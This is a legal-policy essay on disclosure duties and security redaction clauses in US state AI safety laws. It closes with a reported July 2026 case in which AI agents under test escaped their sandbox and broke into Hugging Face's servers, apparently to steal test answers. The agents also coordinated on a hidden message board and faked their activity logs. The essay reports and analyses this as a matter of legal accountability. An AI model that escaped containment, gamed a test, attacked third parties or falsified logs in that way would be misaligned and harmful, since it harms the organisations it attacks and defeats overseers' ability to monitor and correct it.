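# Security exemptions in AI safety and welfare law: what may be withheld from regulators, by whom and for how long

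## Disclosure duties, security exemptions and secure channels

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence increasingly require developers to disclose its dangers. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give information to a regulator, affected persons or the public. The same laws usually contain a security exemption, a clause that limits the duty in order to protect national security, public safety or cybersecurity. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish and report information, but allow them to redact some of what they publish on security grounds.

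Some officials also want powers of emergency intervention, which would let them take steps such as pausing an AI system or shutting it down before the usual review or notice. There are also proposals for laws on the welfare of AI systems, in case they have interests that a developer could harm. Little of this is law yet, but a duty to report how a company treats its systems would face the familiar objection that the report might reveal something dangerous.

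A disclosure can have three audiences with different needs. A regulator needs enough detail to judge whether a developer has broken the law or should change something. Affected persons need to know what happened to them. For example, a bank that an AI agent has broken into has to learn how the agent got in before it can fix the vulnerability and warn its customers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) mentions such attacks. The public needs less technical detail, but voters and journalists need the outline because they judge the regulator as well as the developer.

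An exemption can withhold information from one audience while leaving it available to others. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that licensed outside testers give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendation would leave open how much the public sees. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request government records, but agencies may withhold information from the public if an executive order allows them to keep it secret and they have in fact classified it properly, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. The agencies themselves continue to use the information.

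Security clauses limit disclosure in four ways:

- A scope exclusion takes an activity out of the law entirely, so that no duty arises. Example: state disclosure laws do not apply to information that a federal agency shares with a state body, under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010).
- Redaction removes passages from a document and leaves the rest for the reader. Example: federal officials mark which portions of a document are classified, so that they can strike those and release the others.
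- A delay clause postpones a disclosure for a stated time without cancelling it. Example: a federal secret may carry a date, often ten years off, on which it automatically stops being secret.
- A secure channel carries sensitive information to a limited group of authorised officials and no further. Example: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants, itself holds classified information, as the NRC's *Information Security* page explains.

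Scope exclusions do the most damage to oversight, partly because they leave no trace, whereas someone who sees a redaction can at least ask what it covers.

### How classification works in the United States

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret under its own rules and that only cleared people who need it may see. In the United States, the president sets almost all of these rules. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Lauren Harper names nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as the most notable exception. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs everything else.

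Under that order, an official may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have original classification authority, the formal power to declare information secret for the first time. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must belong to one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, and weaknesses in systems or infrastructure that bear on national security. Finally, the official must reasonably expect a leak to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified.

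The president, the vice president, agency heads and other presidential designees have this authority, along with officials to whom they delegate it in writing. The Department of War alone has hundreds of such officials, according to an Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026). Many more people classify derivatively, which requires no special authority. They copy or summarise a secret and carry its marking over to the new document. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, there were 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones in the 2017 fiscal year, a ratio of more than 800 to one.

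Information is classified as Confidential if a leak could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance (an official finding that they may see such information up to a stated level), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information. Under the federal energy regulator's rules, published on govinfo, a personnel officer keeps a current list of cleared staff, who may see classified material only if they need it for their duties.

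An AI company cannot classify its own documents, because none of its employees has the authority and a safety report it writes for itself about its own model is not government information. If an agency's contractor, licensee or grantee produces something that seems to require classification, it must protect the material and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A developer that redacts a passage "for national security" is therefore relying on the redaction clause in the AI statute. The safeguards of the classification system (a trained official, a written reason and an expiry date) apply only if the legislature wrote them into that statute.

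When the government tests AI models itself, it can classify the findings. In June 2026 President Trump told agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking AI models, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Officials also have a lesser label, controlled unclassified information, for material that the government or someone working for it holds and that needs safeguarding but isn't classified. Contractors often have trouble telling what this label covers, according to Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026).

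### Why a state regulator may have no cleared staff

Only the federal government grants security clearances, and states must nominate officials for them, a speaker told Huo (2017) after a hearing on cyberattacks against energy companies. Under the Obama administration's 2010 order, a federal agency must sponsor each state official, normally for a clearance no higher than Secret. Federal inspectors must accredit the office where the state will use or store classified papers. A governor may gain access without a background investigation after signing a nondisclosure agreement, but may not pass that access on to anyone else. The order's list of state personnel covers elected and appointed officials, police, firefighters, health professionals and emergency managers, so it is unclear whether it includes a career analyst in a state AI office.

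Clearances can also take a long time to get. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, quoted the head of the American Gas Association telling senators that he had applied to the Department of Energy for a clearance well over a year earlier and still had none, although he already held one from the Department of Defense. Sharing secrets with people who have clearances also means withholding them from everyone else, and FAS's *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* called the arrangement a mixed blessing that some qualified people may choose to forgo. A state regulator who accepts a clearance will learn things that state law can no longer require anyone to release.

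Clearances matter only for information that the federal government has classified. A developer's own account of a security flaw is usually not classified, and a state can protect it under its own law. Many states already protect energy infrastructure information this way, as the National Governors Association's *How States are Protecting Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* notes. In an emergency, a federal agency head may also show classified information to an uncleared person to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

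### The rule against hiding violations

Federal officials may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not use it to delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security. Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's 2009 executive order on classification contains this ban, and the April 1982 order has it in nearly the same words.

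Executive Order 13526 remains in force. In August 2026 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under the order. He named it as the source of the current rules in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

The ban's weakness is that it depends on the official's purpose. Classifying a report to hide a violation breaks the rule, but classifying the same report because it describes a real weakness in a defence network does not, even if this also hides the violation. An official would give the same written reason in either case. The rule also applies only to people who classify information, so it does not cover a company that redacts its own report under an AI statute.

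### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

If an AI agent breaks into a company through a flaw in common software and the agent's developer reports exactly how, other attackers can use the report until the software's maker has fixed the flaw and customers have installed the fix. AI has made this problem worse. Federal News Network traced the June 2026 order to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that far outpace humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The order also set up a clearinghouse, which Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as a Treasury-led body to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Coordinating patches would achieve little if every finding were made public on the first day.

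Weapons are a harder case than software flaws because nobody can patch them. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom referred to multiple apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products. A full public account of one such attempt would include the questions the model answered, which would show others what to ask. A delay clause suits a software flaw, which loses most of its value to attackers once the fix is installed everywhere, but it helps much less with a weapon design, which may be just as dangerous in twenty years.

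After Trump said that an official could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official warned that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). Companies may also share less information if sharing it hurts them. The speaker Huo interviewed said firms need assurance that the government will not use what they share to penalise them.

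One argument for disclosure is that much of what goes wrong with an AI model happens on the developer's own computers, where regulators can't see it. A regulator learns only what somebody tells it, and a developer with a broad exemption decides which of its own failures to leave out. Outside auditors help to some extent, but a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. The experts Newsom convened recommended wider incident reporting, and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for the most serious incidents.

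The arguments for secrecy and disclosure conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different audiences. The danger of a leaked exploit is a strong reason to keep it from the public, but a weak one when the recipient is a regulator that can store it securely. The regulator depends on the developer for information, so there is good reason to tell it everything, though this only partly supports publication. A secure channel therefore gives each side most of what it wants, provided the regulator has staff who are authorized to receive the information and can keep it safe. Keeping it safe is not trivial, because an office that holds every developer's unpatched flaws is a valuable target for attackers.

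### When the exemption swallows the rule

Critics of a legal exemption often complain that it swallows the rule. This complaint can be tested if it means that the exemption covers the cases most in need of oversight.

Whether an exemption defeats the purpose of a disclosure rule depends on which reports it affects and what it withholds, not only on how often developers invoke it. Suppose developers file 100 incident reports in a year, five of which concern serious harm, and invoke the exemption in six, including all five serious ones. The exemption affects only 6% of reports, but it defeats the rule's purpose because those include all the reports the legislature cared about most. If developers had instead redacted a server address in sixty minor reports, the rule would still serve its purpose.

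Security exemptions are unusually likely to defeat disclosure duties in AI law, because more serious reports tend to be more sensitive. A report about a chatbot that insults customers is safe for anyone to read, but a report about a model that can break into banks may be full of working attacks. Any test of whether an exemption defeats a duty must also specify to whom the duty is owed. If the regulator receives the whole text and the public receives a redacted one, the exemption may have defeated the duty to the public while leaving the duty to the regulator intact.

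### Five questions for any exemption

The wording of a security exemption largely determines what may be withheld from regulators, by whom and for how long. Five questions help identify the provisions that matter most. US classification rules cover all five, so they are a fair benchmark for newer laws, even though officials have long classified too much.

1. Who invokes the exemption? In US classification it is a government official with annual training in the rules, who faces sanctions for knowing, wilful or negligent misuse. An AI developer that redacts its own report has an obvious interest in the result.

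2. Who still sees the facts? Cleared people with a need to know do. If the answer for some other law is "nobody outside the company", no secure channel exists, whatever the statute promises about oversight.

3. How long does it last? The classifying official must set a date or an event at which secrecy ends. The default is ten years and the usual maximum 25, with longer periods for the identities of human intelligence sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. No information may stay classified indefinitely.

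4. Who reviews it? Where nobody outside does, the exemption is self-judging: it applies whenever the party invoking it says so. US officials who hold classified information may challenge its status without retribution, and members of the public may request a declassification review. Both can appeal to an interagency panel, whose decisions only the president can overturn. The panel is slow. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed its own deadline.

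5. What record remains? Each classified document must show its level, who classified it, when the secrecy ends and a concise reason, unless those details would themselves reveal a secret. A record of single decisions is not enough to run the test for a swallowed rule, which needs totals. ISOO stopped publishing government-wide totals after 2017 because the agencies' data were too poor to use, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and so for the largest secrecy system in the country nobody can currently say how often officials invoke it.

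## California, New York and Illinois: what developers may withhold, and from whom

California was the first state to impose disclosure duties on the developers of the most powerful models, through *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), replaced the original article with a new one. Much of the new text came from California (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the governor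 signed it on 6 July 2026, while *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the date as 7 July.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois developers have another year after that before they must publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

All three acts define a frontier developer as a person who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report certain incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. Large ones must also publish their safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and tell the state regularly about risks from using their models internally.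 The acts impose civil penalties for failing to report an incident only on large developers, so a smaller one that breaks this rule faces no fine under them.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The three acts define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
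- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a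 way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

These thresholds are high. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has nothing to report. If an AI agent breaks into a bank and causes $200 million of damage, the first and third categories don't apply because there is no bodily injury, and the second probably doesn't because the damage is below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, is the only one that requires no actual harm. It applies only if the episode showed a "materially increased" risk, and the developer makes that judgement first, usually without outside scrutiny.

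California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more narrowly for its reporting duty than for its whistleblower protections. Under the whistleblower provisions, tampering with or stealing model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in property damage, even if no one is injured.

A California developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the developer must report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and the developer must notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin, at the latest, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin on discovery, which the act does not define, so a developer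 still investigating whether its model caused an injury can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident.

In all three states, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report can go to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police, so the office that oversees AI may not learn of an urgent incident any sooner than a less urgent one.

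The states' incident reporting forms must cover four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The list does not require a developer to explain how its safeguards failed, name the people harmed or describe the repair. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but none of the acts requires it to.

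The narrow definition probably keeps more information from regulators than any of the security exemptions do, because developers don't have to report events that fall outside it.

### Redactions in published documents

The main security exemption is a redaction clause that the three states share almost word for word. When a developer publishes a document its state's act requires, it may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. It may also redact to comply with any other federal or state law.

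The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer that believes the explanation would be dangerous may therefore shorten or omit it. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

None of the acts sets an end date for redactions. An AI developer may destroy the original document after five years and leave the redaction in place permanently. Federal classification normally expires after ten years, when the government still has the document.

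Under the act, a redaction must be necessary, and a developer's belief that it is necessary isn't enough, so the exemption is not formally self-judging. A document with needless redactions arguably fails to comply with the act, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for that. In practice, the developer's judgement stands unless the attorney general sues, and the attorney general's office would have to suspect that a redaction was needless without having read the passage.

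The clause covers only documents that developers publish, such as frameworks and transparency reports. It does not let developers redact incident reports, but they hardly need to because those reports require so little information.

Large developers can also withhold information by leaving it out of summaries. They must publish "summaries" of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, but not the assessments themselves. Omissions from a summary don't count as redactions, so the developer doesn't have to justify them or keep the missing material for five years. A separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits what can be omitted, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that concealed a failed test might well break this ban, but it would be much harder to challenge one that mentioned the failure and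 left out how bad it was.

### What the state does with the reports it receives

All three states receive incident reports and large developers' summaries of internal-use risk, and exempt both from their public-records laws. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such an exemption, and the California Legislature found that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But the exemption covers the entire report, including parts that pose no such risk, and has no end date.

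Two of these exemptions appear to contain drafting errors. New York exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 of its act, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", although its whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A court would probably overlook both errors, but a journalist seeking such a report could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

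Access is limited inside government as well. California and Illinois must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. New York must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict them to staff authorised to know. No one needs a federal security clearance to send or read the reports. Developers send only summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer picks the schedule and notifies the state in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to it. Illinois's clause also mentions the agency's agreement, but it is unclear whether this applies to the schedule or only to later updates.

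Officials in California and Illinois may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but may still send the report after doing so. New York's provision is weaker because its office "may consider" the same risks but does not have to.

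According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the RAISE Act "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's law. The Act expands access only for officials. New York's office may send reports to any other governmental entity and must consider sending them to the attorney general, but the reports remain exempt from public-records law after they are shared. None of the three states includes the people or companies harmed by an incident among the recipients.

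The closest thing to a public account of incidents is each state's annual report to the governor and legislature, which gives "anonymized and aggregated" information about them. The first reports are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. They must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The states don't have to count redactions, so the reports won't show how often developers use the redaction clause or whether they use it mostly in serious cases.

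### Federal activity and federal reporting

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion narrows the scope of each act wherever the act uses the term. If a federal agency planned a cyber operation with a frontier model, the developer would not have to assess the operation's risk in its framework or summarise it for the state. Two of the four incident categories would not apply either, because they refer to catastrophic risk.

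The other two categories don't use the term. If an agency lost control of a model and someone was injured, the plain wording of all three acts would still require the developer to report it. It is unclear whether lawmakers intended this.

The exclusion covers only lawful activity, so someone has to decide whether the agency acted lawfully. A state official will rarely have the facts to do that. The developer may have them, but a contract or classification rules may prevent it from sharing them.

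Under another, potentially more important clause, SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. On an ordinary reading, the act still covers a developer that trains a model for the military, because the training is the developer's own activity. But if the contract forbids the developer to tell anyone about a particular system, the contract prevails. The word "strictly" should prevent a developer from relying on a contract that merely makes reporting awkward. Still, a federal entity and a developer can override a state disclosure duty through a contract that the state may never see. The operative sections of the New York and Illinois acts contain no such clause.

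All three states may also accept federal incident reporting in place of their own. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent, but it need not require any report to the state:

- California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a suitable federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that declares it will follow that standard, and does, counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section. California may then receive nothing.
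- New York has the same arrangement, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original.
- Illinois's agency must designate standards that qualify, and a developer can use one to satisfy the whole act. In return the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Illinois has no rule about copies.

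New York's version is the best for a regulator, but it could still fail if the federal government classified the reports, because the state office could not receive them without staff with security clearances, and the act does not provide for any. Latham & Watkins point out that federal review of new models under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, and that the substitution clauses would matter if the federal government went further.

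### Whether the regulator sees the redacted text

New York's original bill would have let developers withhold parts of their safety protocols from the public but not from the state. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, a developer would have had to publish its protocol "with appropriate redactions" and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It would also have had to show that copy to the state attorney general and the homeland security division on request.

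New York's amended act, set out in S. 8828, no longer gives any official access to the unredacted versions of developers' safety frameworks. It has the same redaction clause and five-year retention rule as California's law. New York's lawmakers kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, a requirement to describe safety plans in detail, and a dedicated office that developers pay for. That office may have more staff time to read frameworks than California's does, but it will see only the redacted text available to everyone else.

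The office might be able to require unredacted frameworks by regulation. Section 1429 allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Developers would probably object that the statute gives them a right to redact, which a regulation cannot take away. The office could answer that the right applies only when a developer "publishes" a document, and that a confidential transmission isn't publication. The office seems to have the better reading, but it would be safer for the legislature to write the power into the act.

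In Illinois, a private auditor will see more than the state does. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, keep what it sees confidential, and take no notes or copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

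The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which includes the redaction clause. An auditor can therefore compare the redacted document with the original and say whether the redactions were necessary. No one else in the three states both has the original text and is expressly assigned to check redactions against it. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the audit doesn't cover it.

After receiving the auditor's report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If the auditor criticises a redaction, the developer can redact the details of the criticism on the same grounds. Officials may ask to see the report, but the act again grants access "with redactions".

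The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, contains the same provisions, so they were not a last-minute mistake. The enacted text defines "frontier developer" differently and has a different section on local government powers, but its clauses on audits, redactions and incident reports match the amendment's.

Illinois exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession from its Freedom of Information Act, although it does not require developers to hand one over. The drafters evidently expected that the state might sometimes hold one, perhaps because a developer had volunteered it or a court had ordered its disclosure.

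### An example: a redacted biological-risk result

Suppose a large developer tests a new model before release. With the model's help, people without laboratory training complete six of the ten steps needed to produce a dangerous virus, compared with two without it. In its transparency report, the developer concludes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It blacks out both figures and the names of the steps, and gives "public safety" as the reason.

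| Who | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Cannot read it | Cannot read it | Cannot read it |
| The office that oversees AI | No right to the original | No right to the original, but could try to create one by regulation | No right to the original |
| The attorney general | No right under the act; would need other legal powers | Same | Same |
| An outside auditor | No audit required | No audit required | Can read it from 2028, under the developer's security rules |
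| Staff who assess these risks | May report a suspected violation to the attorney general | The act has no whistleblower clause | May report a suspected violation to the attorney general |

The names of the steps could help somebody make the virus, so there is a good case for redacting them. Publishing the figures would give an attacker some help by showing that the model is useful, but it would also show everyone else how much depends on the safeguards. A reviewer with the whole text might keep the names secret and release the figures, but in California and New York no outsider has that job.

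A reader who objects to a withheld passage has few options. Every transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, but the developer doesn't have to give a useful answer. A public-records request won't produce the passage because the state doesn't have it. A private lawsuit fails too, because New York and Illinois expressly rule out private actions under their acts and California allows only its attorney general to sue for the penalty.

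To contest the redaction, an attorney general would have to get the text, through a subpoena or during a lawsuit, and then persuade a court that the redaction was unnecessary. If the attorney general won, the developer would face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation in New York and Illinois. For the smallest company that counts as large, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The penalty provisions don't address release of the passage, so a developer could lose the case, pay the penalty and still argue that the text should stay hidden.

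An attorney general is most likely to learn of an improper redaction from an employee. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish staff who assess or manage these risks for going to the attorney general, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. This still depends on an employee being willing to risk their career to report a redaction.

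### Trade secrets and the public interest

Suppose the developer had instead called the two figures a trade secret because they reveal how its testing works. The acts treat this reason like the others. The developer may redact the figures if doing so is necessary to protect the secret, however badly the public needs the information. None of the three acts has a public-interest override, which would allow a regulator or court to order disclosure when the public's need outweighs the developer's commercial interest.

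The argument for an override starts from the difference between trade secrets and the other grounds for redaction. When the ground is public safety, officials can judge whether redacting or disclosing the information would better protect people. A trade-secret redaction sets a company's profits against other people's safety, and the acts favor the company whenever the secret is real. Test results are also an odd thing to protect as trade secrets. A new training method is valuable because competitors can't copy it, but a developer may want to hide a bad result on a biological test mainly because customers and regulators would react to it. The California Legislature justified SB 53 partly by finding that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. It makes little sense to require the reports and then let developers withhold parts of them to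 protect their commercial interests.

Developers have serious arguments for withholding details of their tests. A detailed account of a test can reveal how a company trains its models and what its safeguards look for, and competitors, some of them abroad, would read it closely. If a regulator releases a secret by mistake, no appeal can make it secret again. Companies that expect officials to publish their worst results may also run fewer tests or write less down, which would leave everyone knowing less. This last argument is the strongest, because the acts depend heavily on assessments that developers design and carry out themselves.

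An override also faces a constitutional objection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's confidential health and safety data as property. The government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for data submitted after the law warned that officials might disclose it. A state that wants an override should therefore enact it before collecting the information.

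Most of the developers' reply concerns publication, so it is much weaker against an override that only lets the regulator read the passage in confidence. A trade secret normally remains one when its owner shares it under a duty of secrecy. Leaks would still be a risk, but these states already trust their offices with confidential incident reports. Illinois also requires developers to show the same unredacted documents to a private auditor, whom they choose and pay, and it is hard to see why letting the attorney general read them would be less safe.

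## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: what had to be reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. California's SB 53, in force for six months, was the only state law that might have required a report of the breach, because the New York and Illinois acts had not yet taken effect.

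### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company counted more than 17,000 automated actions, and it was still unclear whether the intruder had taken customer or partner data, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion by itself. OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

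On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. KQED reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs, and it found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Its representative described the search at a California legislative hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The search is a good argument for disclosure, because Anthropic might never have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet.

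OpenAI's witness at the same hearing, John Lindsay, promised a full post-mortem. It came out in late August, alongside an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board, that 700 of them had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

The outside researchers agreed to OpenAI's request to limit their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

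California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into other incidents involving OpenAI's models, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A coalition of attorneys general also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

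Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms.

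No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Three categories that require harm

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the definition of a critical safety incident in California law and concluded that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state.

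Three of the four categories do not apply because they require actual harm, and this breach injured nobody and cost relatively little money. One of the three is loss of control. The breach fits the ordinary meaning of that term well, but the statute counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. For the same reason, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report any of the 80 losses of control that Bonta cites, unless somebody was hurt or the deception category applies.

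Under the interpretation in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, European law has a similar gap. The only category of serious incident that might cover the breach is serious harm to property, and "property" there seems to mean physical objects.

### The deception category

That leaves the deception category, which has three elements. The breach must satisfy all of them.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could argue either way about whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the developer. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception is also hard to define for software, especially if the definition depends on intentions.

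The August findings make this element much easier to satisfy. An agent that falsifies a log of its own actions misleads anyone who relies on the log. If OpenAI used those logs to monitor the agents, falsifying them very likely counts as a deceptive technique under the statute.

**The evaluation exception.** The statute excludes deception only within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside this exception because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as the two knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

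KQED, by contrast, reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading leaves out the words "designed to elicit this behavior". If every evaluation were exempt, developers would not have to report anything deceptive that a model did during testing, when they run the models they understand least. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better. It also gives the exception a sensible purpose, which is to spare developers from reporting deception tests that worked as planned.

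**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. The break-in injured nobody and fell far short of a mass-casualty event.

The opposing argument is also reasonable, because the statutory definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers models that evade their developer's control and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this breach involved both. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Having published this, OpenAI will have some trouble arguing that the breach showed nothing new about the danger.

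The act doesn't specify what "increased" is measured against. A developer could argue that its model was just as dangerous the day before the breach, so the breach revealed a risk without increasing it. A regulator could answer that "demonstrates" refers to revealing a risk, and that the risk should be compared with what people previously believed it to be. The regulator's reading seems better suited to a reporting law, but a cautious lawyer could defend either.

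A company has to report only if all three elements hold, so moderate doubts about each combine into a large doubt about whether it must report. Suppose its lawyer puts the chances at 80% for deception, 80% for falling outside the exception and 40% for increased risk. If the three are independent, the chance that the company has to report is about 26%.

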